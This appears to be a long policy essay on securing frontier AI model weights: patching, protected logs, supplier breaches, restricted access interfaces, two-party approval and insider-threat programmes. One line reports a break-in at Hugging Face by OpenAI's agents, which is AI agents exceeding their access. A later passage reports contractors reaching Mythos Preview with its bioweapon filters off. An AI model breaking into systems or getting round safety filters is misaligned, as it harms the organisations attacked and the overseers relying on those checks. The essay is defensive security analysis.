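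Old passwords, tokens and accounts need a separate clean-up, because a new sign-in rule often doesn't cover them. The team can start with any that give access to the weights or the systems that manage them, switch each one off for a few days, and delete it if nothing breaks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked, half of the leaks occurred in the 95 days before the attack, so a yearly clean-up would come too late for many of these victims.

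### Patching faster than attackers can work

Companies have become slower at fixing the flaws that matter most. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this partly to the median organisation having 50% more of these flaws to fix.

Even installing every patch immediately would leave an organisation exposed for a time. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. An organisation that then took 43 days to install the patch would be exposed for about 50 days, and faster patching could remove at most 43 of them. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sources, and the average can include a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for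 months.

Attackers also keep using old flaws. RAND describes a breach at the password manager company LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. A lab should therefore include personal devices used for work in its list of exposed systems, or stop those devices from connecting.

AI leaves less time to patch each flaw. Researchers and software companies use it to find more flaws, so there are more patches to install. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that attackers can use it to turn a published flaw into a working attack, in some cases within hours instead of months. With weekly patching, a new patch waits three and a half days on average, more than eight times the ten-hour figure in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. If that figure is even roughly right, weekly patching is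 too slow for exposed systems.

Help Net Security attributes the 2025 breach figures to slow patching rather than AI, since Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Kutscher likewise says that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures. Both assessments describe a period before models such as Mythos Preview appeared, so a lab should plan for worse conditions than those of 2025.

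Office computers can install updates automatically, with a small test group receiving them a few hours early. Systems that outsiders can reach need a faster response, so someone on call needs the authority to disconnect a service or block outside connections when no patch exists yet. VPN gateways and routers deserve special attention because espionage groups target them and they often can't run the usual monitoring software.

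Training clusters are harder to update, since an update may interrupt a run that costs millions of dollars. If the cluster has no direct connection to the internet, the lab can reasonably delay some updates until a planned pause. But updates to the machines that staff use to reach the cluster can't wait, because an intruder would come through those machines.

### Logs that an intruder can't erase

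An intruder who gains administrator rights on a machine can usually delete its logs. The lab can protect these logs by immediately sending each entry to a separate store, where nobody can change or delete it for a fixed period. The store needs its own administrators and sign-in, or one stolen account could give an intruder access to both the machine and the store.

A lab worried about state attackers should keep its most important logs for at least 18 months, starting with those for sign-ins, access to the weights, large transfers and network devices. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, which means they would have lost the record of the break-in in more than half of the espionage cases. Intruders using one tool, Brickstorm, stayed for nearly 400 days. The extra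 storage is worth paying for, because without these logs a lab may not be able to tell whether somebody copied a model.

Logs stop an intruder only if someone responds to them. In 34% of Mandiant's cases, victims learned about the breach from an outsider. Minor alerts also matter more than they used to, because criminals who specialise in breaking in now pass their access to other gangs much faster. Kutscher reports that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a team leaves a routine malware warning until the morning, the second gang may have had access all night. After the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

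RAND expects much stronger logging at SL4, including hardware that protects the records. Keeping logs in a separate store with strict deletion rules is weaker, because a very capable attacker might break into that store too, but a lab can have one running within weeks.

### Breaches that come through suppliers

Outside companies and their software were involved in 48% of the breaches that Verizon studied, and the number of such breaches rose 60% in a year. Two cases from 2026 show how these breaches affect AI companies.

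The first began on 11 May, when attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used collection of free programming tools. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) describes it as part of a larger campaign involving hundreds of malicious software packages, some linked to compromised projects from the French AI lab Mistral. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers then got into some of the company's internal code and took what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls limited credential material. The affected code repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them and ask Mac users to update its apps.

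OpenAI says it found no evidence that the attackers reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or that they used the stolen credentials. This is the company's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

Stronger sign-in would not have prevented the TanStack attack, because nobody stole a password. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* explains that the attackers exploited a mistake in the system that automatically builds and publishes TanStack's software, so the malicious versions carried genuine signatures.

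After an earlier incident, OpenAI had started to introduce settings that would have stopped this attack. They included a minimum age for new packages, which gives others time to spot malware before a company installs it. But OpenAI was introducing the settings in stages, and the two devices had not yet received them. A lab that introduces a protection in stages should start with people who can reach the most sensitive code, and count the devices still waiting. It should also keep certificates and passwords out of ordinary code repositories, where one infected laptop can expose them.

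A minimum age for packages is meant to keep out malicious updates, but it also delays security fixes, which leaves known flaws open for longer. The lab can apply the delay by default and let the security team approve urgent fixes after a quick check.

The second case involved Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and found that a criminal group had taken account and billing information, as well as secrets such as the keys that programs use to connect to each other. On 24 October, intruders got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines and accessed internal data, datasets and other AI-related material. Greig doesn't mention stolen model weights, but the "AI-related"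 material could include them.

Stolen keys to AI services are easy to turn into money. Google's investigators found criminals reselling access to models that other companies were paying for, which cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day. A sudden jump in usage can therefore be the first sign of a leaked key.

Fireworks did not tell Notion, which makes workplace software, about the problem until 2 November, nine days after the second break-in, and Notion learned only on 6 November that its customers' data might be affected. By then Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. A lab should be able to do the same within an hour, so it needs to know in advance which suppliers can reach its weights, code or credentials, and who has the authority to cut them off.

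## Reducing who and what can reach the weights

Gathering the weights on a few monitored systems does little good if hundreds of people and programs can still read them there. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights in full, so a lab can remove that permission from nearly everyone. Removing unused permissions takes days or weeks. Building the software needed to remove the rest may take most of a year, so both jobs should start immediately.

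### Finding out who can read the weights today

The storage system's own list of permitted users is too short. RAND treats three things as sensitive: direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or settings that affect their security. An engineer who can edit the training program could make it write out a copy, even without permission to open the files. A full list therefore includes:

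- people and automated accounts that can open the files
- administrators of storage, backups and encryption keys
- anyone who can change a program that reads the weights
- anyone who can grant these rights, to themselves or to others
- staff of any cloud company that stores or runs the model

At a hypothetical lab, 30 people can open the weight files, 15 others are administrators, 70 more can change the training code, and 25 automated accounts have access. The lab must guard 140 routes to the weights, although its storage system lists only 30 people.

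Labs often sell their models through other companies' clouds, and it is easy to forget that those companies' staff may be able to reach the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark bars all outside services from accessing the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the stronger security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, requires cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including approval of access. This condition is weaker than RAND's because a partner's administrator might still be able to read the files.

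The team can then compare the list with the access logs and remove every right that nobody has used for three months. This rarely disrupts work, since the lab can restore a right the same day if someone needs it.

### Using a model without being able to copy it

The people left on the list can do much of their work through a restricted interface, without reading the weights. RAND describes three kinds of interface for SL3, and a separate procedure for the few occasions when the lab needs another copy of the weights.

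| Type of access | What a person can do | What prevents theft | RAND's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Send text and get answers, or run standard training | No function gives out the weights | Training only for trusted researchers |
| Own code with capped output | Run any program on the weights | Very little data can leave | 100 people |
| Isolated room | Work freely, even reading the weights | No network connection, and no devices in or out | 50 people |
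| Authorised copying | Set up a copy, for example in a new data centre | Several people approve each copy, including a senior executive | 20 people |

Reviewed functions suit the most people, but the security team has to design them carefully. RAND warns that a function which returns one weight at a time is unsafe, because a program can call it repeatedly until it has every weight. A researcher who can supply their own formula for scoring the model's answers could also use that formula to extract the weights. For further training, RAND suggests one function that runs the model on the researcher's examples and another that takes the corrections and works them back through the model.

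Some research can't be done through fixed functions. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) gives users full access to the weights. People who depend on these tools need capped output or the isolated room. The room is the most flexible option, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people.

### One researcher's fine-tuning job

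Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model better at reading contracts, and the training run takes three days.

Under the old arrangement, she copies the model to her team's storage, writes a training program and starts it. When the run fails, she opens the weights to look for the fault. She later saves five snapshots of the new model, and a colleague copies the best one. There are now seven more sets of weights, counting her working copy, and the whole team can read most of them.

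Under the new arrangement, she sends her examples and settings to a training service. The service loads the weights on the controlled machines, runs the job and saves each snapshot in the central store with an owner and a deletion date. She can follow the error rate and send prompts to the new model, but she can't download it.

| Task | Before | After | Slower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the model | Two hours to copy it | Minutes to select it | No |
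| Change the examples or settings | Minutes | Minutes | No |
| Run the training | Three days | Three days | No |
| Use a new scoring formula | Minutes | One day for a security review | Yes |
| Look at individual weights | Minutes | Half a day for approval and a supervised session | Yes |
| Share the result | A colleague copies the files | A colleague gets permission to use the model | No |

A job that needs both a new formula and a look at the weights takes a day and a half longer. If one job in five is like that, the average job grows by 0.3 days, or about 10%. The burden would be uneven, because researchers who study the inside of models would face the delay almost every day. The lab should build the capped-output environment for them early, or they will press for permanent exemptions.

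At least one lab has started to collect real figures. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, reported in October 2026 that the company had built prototype environments with extreme security and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. The update gives no results. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments in the near future, which is simpler than moving its research there.

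### Approval and time limits for the exceptions

Anyone who still needs direct access should have to request it each time. Under multi-party authorisation, the person states which files they need, why, and for how long, and a second person approves or refuses the request. The system grants access only after approval, records both names, and ends it when the time runs out.

RAND applies the same principle to code. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass the rule by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface's code takes effect. Otherwise an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. A lab will sometimes need an urgent repair, so it should have two people on call who can approve one,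 rather than an emergency password that one person can use alone.

Approval only helps if the approver reads the request, which is hard to ensure. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a similar problem with Claude Code, whose users must approve many of its commands before they run. The company found this review weak against harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because nearly all commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for the weights should be much rarer, particularly once the restricted interfaces work. If an approver sees ten a day, the lab should improve the interfaces before it adds more approvers. It can also send an occasional fake request with a poor reason to test whether approvers refuse it.

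Time limits on access make a stolen account less useful. Suppose 40 engineers have permanent access to the weights but each needs it for only four hours a week. Granting access only on request would cut the time available to a thief from 6,720 account-hours a week (40 × 168) to 160, a reduction of about 98%. The benefit is smaller against a patient intruder, who can hide on an engineer's computer until the next session opens.

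### Allowing only approved software

That intruder usually needs to run a program, which an allowlist can prevent. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as harmful, while an allowlist blocks every program the lab hasn't approved. RAND's version for SL4 also requires a thorough security review before each addition to the list.

Servers that hold the weights are the easiest place to start restricting which programs can run, because they run few programs and those seldom change. The team can record what runs for two weeks, investigate anything unexpected and then block any program it hasn't approved. Laptops are harder, since researchers write and run new programs all day. One solution is to let researchers run new code only on separate machines that can't reach the weights.

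An allowlist has a large gap if it includes a general tool such as Python, which will run any script. The lab may also trust the wrong supplier. The malicious TanStack packages carried genuine signatures, so a list that accepted anything with a valid signature could have let them through. As a useful second check, RAND's SL3 benchmark has the lab keep a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the weights' security and frequently compare the running versions with it. Someone should investigate any difference, even though it may be only a mistake.

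### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Simple arithmetic supports the first group up to a point. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief. If these risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft is:

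1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of people. With 1,000 people this comes to 63%, with 100 people to 9.5%, and with 20 people to 2%. Going from 1,000 people to 100 removes about 54 percentage points, and going from 100 to 20 removes less than eight. A lab with hundreds of people on its list can therefore make most of the possible gain before it settles the argument.

The formula treats everyone as equally risky, which strengthens the case for deep cuts. If most of the risk comes from a few careless or disgruntled people, removing careful people's access achieves little, and vetting and monitoring would do more. Deep cuts also leave just twenty people to cover nights, holidays and emergencies, and they may start approving requests without reading them.

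Restricted interfaces narrow the dispute over how many people should have access, because a lab can set a separate limit for each kind of access. Under RAND's SL3 limits, as many as 170 people could have some special form of access if nobody held two forms, but only 20 could make copies, and each copy would need several approvals. A lab can therefore keep the number of people who can copy the weights in the low tens and still protect research by letting a hundred people work on the model with their own code. RAND expects better interfaces to significantly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

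The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the interfaces are secure. If one has a flaw, everyone who uses it may be able to copy the weights. The number of users matters even when the interface works as designed. In RAND's example, each approved researcher is allowed 1 GB of output a month, so one person would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. A hundred people, or an attacker who controlled all their accounts, would need ten months. Individual quotas are therefore safe only if total output is also limited, as RAND recommends.

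Limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people is too strict a first target for a lab with little time. Cutting the number that far before researchers have interfaces that let them work without direct access would stop legitimate research and encourage people to make private copies. The same limit is reasonable for permission to copy the weights, and most labs could probably apply it to copying immediately.

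### What labs say they have done

Anthropic has published the most detail. The table combines its May 2025 report with the Risk Report of February 2026.

| Measure | Anthropic's description | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Staff who need the weights use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval | A dishonest employee with a plausible reason may still get approval |
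| Short sessions | Access expires automatically, and privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour | RAND's SL2 example allows about a minute between uses of the key |
| Approved software | Only approved programs run on employee devices | The 2025 report claims only that this and monitoring software stop less sophisticated malware |
| Approved devices and networks | Only company-managed devices can sign in to systems with weights, and sensitive requests from unapproved networks fail | An intruder could work from an employee's own device |
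| Storage rules | Cloud controls stop anyone writing weights to places outside the protected area | Other kinds of storage need their own controls |

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement accompanying the 2025 report, describes two-party authorisation, stricter code review and software allowlists as established practices at other security-conscious organisations. Another lab could therefore adopt them fairly quickly.

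None of the five measures is a restricted interface in RAND's sense. Approval and expiry control who gets in and for how long, but a person inside may still be able to read the files. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic claims no protection at this level against "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Its descriptions of two-party control don't include the number of employees who fit this definition.

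The company also aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements across its internal systems by July 2027. The public version of its roadmap omits some details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met this goal.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions some evidence that OpenAI may be taking steps similar to Anthropic's, but less detail is public. This makes the two companies' controls almost impossible to compare, and the lack of detail doesn't show that OpenAI's are weaker.

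Nearly all of this is the labs' own account. Anthropic says that outside auditors examined the early design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several standard security certificates, some of which required audits. The review and certificates are evidence of a serious programme, but the public can't tell from them whether an expert attacker could get past two-party control. In 2025 the company also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks, so at least some people or systems were exempt from the rules at that time. Anyone judging a lab should ask how many exemptions remain.

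Anthropic's safety policy allows for independent review, but such review is far from routine. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside party must review a Risk Report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company also considers the report significantly redacted. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since the first version (Anthropic, 2023). Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer.

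### Models used only inside the lab

A lab that ties its access rules to model releases may leave its most capable model exposed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of its internal models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. By August this had changed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's next such report, describes an internal "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Axios, 2026).

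*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", in which a lab would identify every internal model that poses more risk than its best public one and protect those models against at least OC4 attackers by default. This would also let the lab try out stronger security on a few models before extending it to the whole company.

OpenAI already accepts part of this idea. Its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or are expected to reach, its "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. The essay points out that this rule misses small variants that nobody has tested, and that it doesn't cover models just below the Critical level, which may still be more dangerous than anything the company has released.

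The essay recommends closing the first gap with an automatic check of every internal model. The check covers what the model can do, which systems it can reach, what a thief could do with it, and how it differs from its parent model. Until the check is complete, a new variant can inherit its parent's access rules. This takes little work if the training service already saves each snapshot in the central store.

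Extra capability should count for more in this check than missing safeguards. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, fine-tuning can probably remove safeguards easily, so a thief with the weights of a public model could probably produce an unguarded version. Stealing the unguarded version directly would save the thief a little work, but stealing something like Model 2 would provide abilities that the thief can't get from any released model. Variants without safeguards need the same protection as their parent model, and the more capable models should get any stronger protection first.

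Missing safeguards matter much more when an intruder can use a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. This may be the same case as the April 2026 intrusion described earlier. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outsider's tip.

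So separating use from copying appears to have protected the weights, but the contractors could still put dangerous questions to the model. RAND's SL3 benchmark addresses this by ruling out any separate interface that bypasses the usual limits or monitoring on a sufficiently capable model. Researchers need unfiltered models for some safety tests, and they can have them under the same rules as direct access to the weights, with a stated reason, a second person's approval and an expiry date.

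Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now monitors most internal use of its frontier models as agents, although it reviews the records afterwards and doesn't block actions as they happen. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Technical access rules can only partly address the risk of an employee doing so on purpose.

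## Guarding against insiders

A short access list leaves a lab with fewer people to worry about, but those people could do the most damage. An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access an outsider controls. The term covers thieves, spies and honest people with stolen accounts, and a defence against one may not work against another.

### Four kinds of insider

| Insider | How the threat arises | What helps most | What helps little |
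|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntled or self-interested employee | Someone who joined in good faith now wants revenge, money or a head start elsewhere | Alerts on unusual copying, checks when people leave | Background checks at hiring |
| Recruited or coerced employee | An outsider pays, persuades or threatens someone who already works there | A safe way to report approaches, repeated screening | Stronger sign-in |
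| Applicant placed by a state | A state sends someone to apply, perhaps under a false identity | Identity and employment checks, limited access at first | A reporting line for approaches |
| Honest employee with a hijacked account | An outsider steals a sign-in or takes over a computer | Hardware keys, company-managed devices | Any kind of vetting |

Approval by a second person helps against all four, unless two employees work together or an intruder controls both accounts.

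An alert about a large download at three in the morning rarely shows whether the employee or an intruder using the employee's account started it. The security team can block the transfer and then phone the employee rather than email, since an intruder may be reading the employee's messages. If the employee knows nothing about the download, the team locks the account. An employee who did start it may well have an innocent reason.

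### Cases that reached court

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding meanwhile founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

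Google had chances to catch Ding. Prosecutors said that he had an intern use his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. If he signed in to Google's systems from abroad, comparing those sign-ins with the badge records could have exposed this. An alert on uploads to personal accounts might also have caught him, although traffic to Google's own cloud probably looked ordinary inside the company.

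A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge said the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding therefore fits the self-interested employee better than the recruited one. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

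Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). More than four years passed between his first upload and his sentencing, so a lab shouldn't expect the courts to deter many thieves.

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, is still open. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a room where executives met government officials. The company says it used AI to identify the owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

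Prosecutors say they have since found dozens of recordings on Alfozan's computer of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, and that he apparently uploaded some of them to Dropbox. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. If prosecutors are right, OpenAI found the device only after weeks of recording.

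The indictment accuses Alfozan of intercepting conversations, not of espionage or stealing trade secrets (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*). A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Prosecutors then asked the court to take him back into custody, with a hearing due on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives their reasons).

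Alerts on file transfers can't catch a hidden microphone, so a lab also needs to search its meeting rooms. But some of the alleged preparation passed through OpenAI's systems. According to a court filing cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An alert on searches unrelated to a person's job might have led someone to ask why.

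Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI over a presentation that former xAI engineer Xuechen Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, alleging that he discussed confidential information about xAI's Grok 4 model. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026, and xAI can't file the same claim again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* explains that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. The judge called questions about a candidate's past work a routine part of hiring. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets.

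The dismissal did not settle xAI's earlier suit against Li himself. *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) treats that suit as a separate case.

### How states approach lab staff

A state may find it easier to recruit an employee than to get its own candidate hired. In 2019 American prosecutors alleged that Saudi Arabia had recruited two Twitter employees to spy on users, according to The Independent's *Arrest of Saudi for lying to FBI shows kingdom’s reach in US*. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, received a 42-month sentence for spying for the kingdom. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about its critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

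The same article describes how OpenAI trains its staff to recognise when an outsider is targeting them. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The company also warns about seduction and offers of money, and tells staff to wipe whiteboards and not to wear its logo outside the office. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

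Recruitment can also look like an ordinary job offer. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million grant of shares. High pay evidently doesn't guarantee that staff will turn down such offers.

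In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that labs were hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises its findings, which rest on a person familiar with each company's plans:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.
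- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff.
- Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Constantin cites a better source on placed applicants, a filing Anthropic made for investors before its shares began trading. In it, Anthropic said that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, but Anthropic says this one has already happened.

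Labs should start recruiting security specialists early, because people with the right background are scarce. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* puts most salaries for these jobs between $200,000 and about $500,000, so a team of ten would cost $2–5 million a year, which a frontier lab can afford. Anthropic hired nine counter-intelligence staff in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to figures in Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026).

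### Building an insider-threat programme

RAND estimated in 2024 that labs could complete most of its eight urgent measures, which include insider-threat programmes, within about a year. The times below are rough estimates for each step, not published figures. The alerts, checks on departing staff and reporting line can run in parallel once someone is in charge of the programme.

| Step | Rough lead time | Mainly useful against |
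|---|---|---|
| Name an owner and settle the legal basis | 2–6 weeks | Needed for all the others |
| Set alerts on unusual access | Weeks for the first few, 3–6 months to tune them | Disgruntled and recruited staff, hijacked accounts |
| Check what people did before they leave | 2–4 weeks | Disgruntled and self-interested staff |
| Open a safe line for reporting approaches | 2–4 weeks, plus training | Recruitment and coercion |
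| Screen the most sensitive roles | 2–4 months | Placed applicants, people under pressure |
| Begin deeper vetting | A year or more | Placed and recruited agents of a capable state |

**Owner and legal basis.** One senior person should be responsible for the programme, with lawyers and HR involved from the start, because rules on monitoring staff differ between countries and evidence gathered unlawfully may be useless in court. That person also needs direct access to the board, because executives are targets too. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy ensnaring an executive (via The Straits Times).

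The owner also needs the power to move staff. The Indian Express reports that one senior OpenAI executive recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems and in August reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

The first alerts should cover access to the weights, large transfers, uploads to personal accounts and sign-ins from unexpected places. Most alerts will flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of a lab's 5,000 employees are stealing secrets, and that in a year the alerts flag 80% of the thieves and 2% of everyone else. The lab would then investigate four thieves and about 100 innocent people.

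Now suppose the lab watches only the 200 people with the most sensitive access, one of whom is a thief. The same alerts would flag about four innocent people a year, which leaves time to investigate each case properly. The lab would miss thieves elsewhere in the company, but those thieves would find it much harder to reach the weights.

When someone resigns, the lab can remove access the person no longer needs, collect devices and review recent activity. Ding's case suggests that the review should go back at least a year, since a review of the last 90 days might have found nothing. His uploads ended in the spring of 2023, more than seven months before he resigned. Less than two weeks before he left, he made his last download to his own computer, but Google may have had no record of it if he downloaded from his personal account.

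Staff need a named contact for reporting suspicious approaches from outsiders, someone who will answer quickly and can bring in the police. The reporting rules should mention job offers linked to a foreign government, since employees may not think of these as approaches. Amar Ujala relays three warning signs from Eric O'Neill, a former FBI official. The person repeatedly asks about sensitive matters, insists on meeting influential colleagues, or encourages the employee to keep the contact secret.

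People will use the hotline only if reporting doesn't damage their careers. If a foreign official threatens an engineer's parents, the lab may need to take the engineer off a project for a while, but it can continue full pay and keep the reason private.

Screening can begin with the 20 or so people who are allowed to copy the weights, along with system administrators and the insider-threat team. Basic screening means checking identity documents in person and phoning former employers on numbers that the applicant didn't supply. Contractors in the same roles need the same checks.

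Screening at hiring isn't enough. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the first upload, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for 14 months when, prosecutors say, he planted the recorder. In Mint, Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risks, criticises verifying someone's identity once and then trusting them. He has a commercial interest, but these two cases support him. A short review every year, and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role, would be a reasonable start.

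**Deeper vetting** can include checks on finances and foreign contacts, and interviews with people who know the employee. Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants by June 2024, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2024), and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports enhanced vetting at OpenAI a year later. However, companies can't search intelligence agencies' files, so they may not recognise a well-prepared agent. Gekker and colleagues' priorities for public-private cooperation include vetting adapted to sensitive AI work and sharing classified threat intelligence with labs. Because deeper vetting depends on governments, a lab should ask for help long before it needs the results.

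### Trust, fairness and whistleblowing

Heavy monitoring may drive away the researchers a lab most needs. They can easily find work at a competitor and would take their know-how with them, so a badly designed monitoring programme could cause some of the losses it was meant to prevent.

Staff don't always resist security, though. Five people told The Indian Express that some OpenAI employees had complained for years that controls were too lax, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Those employees wanted tighter control of information, but that doesn't mean they wanted the company to watch them. To respect that difference, a lab can log activity on sensitive systems rather than read private messages, and tell staff what it records. It can also require a second person's approval before anyone opens an individual's record, and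 delete old records on a fixed schedule.

Vetting can turn into discrimination by nationality. Mint reports that the leading labs employ many foreign nationals, that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and that several Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals as a security vulnerability.

Even if these officials are right about the average risk, nationality is a poor test. The invented lab has 5,000 employees, five of them thieves. If 1,000 of the employees, including three of the thieves, came from one country, an employee from that country would be six times as likely to be a thief as anyone else (0.3% against 0.05%). Yet dismissing all 1,000 would remove 997 innocent people and leave two thieves in place. Suspicion would also discourage the staff most exposed to foreign pressure from reporting it.

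A fairer rule applies the same checks to everyone in the same role and covers specific risks, such as threats, large debts or undisclosed outside work. Ding never told Google about his ties to two Chinese companies. Requiring staff to declare outside jobs, and checking whether they do, would address that risk without asking where anyone was born. People who fail a check should get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone outside the security team.

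Employees whose relatives live under a hostile government are more exposed to coercion than their colleagues, even if the lab treats everyone equally. The lab can offer these employees help, and two-person approval limits what any one of them could be forced to do.

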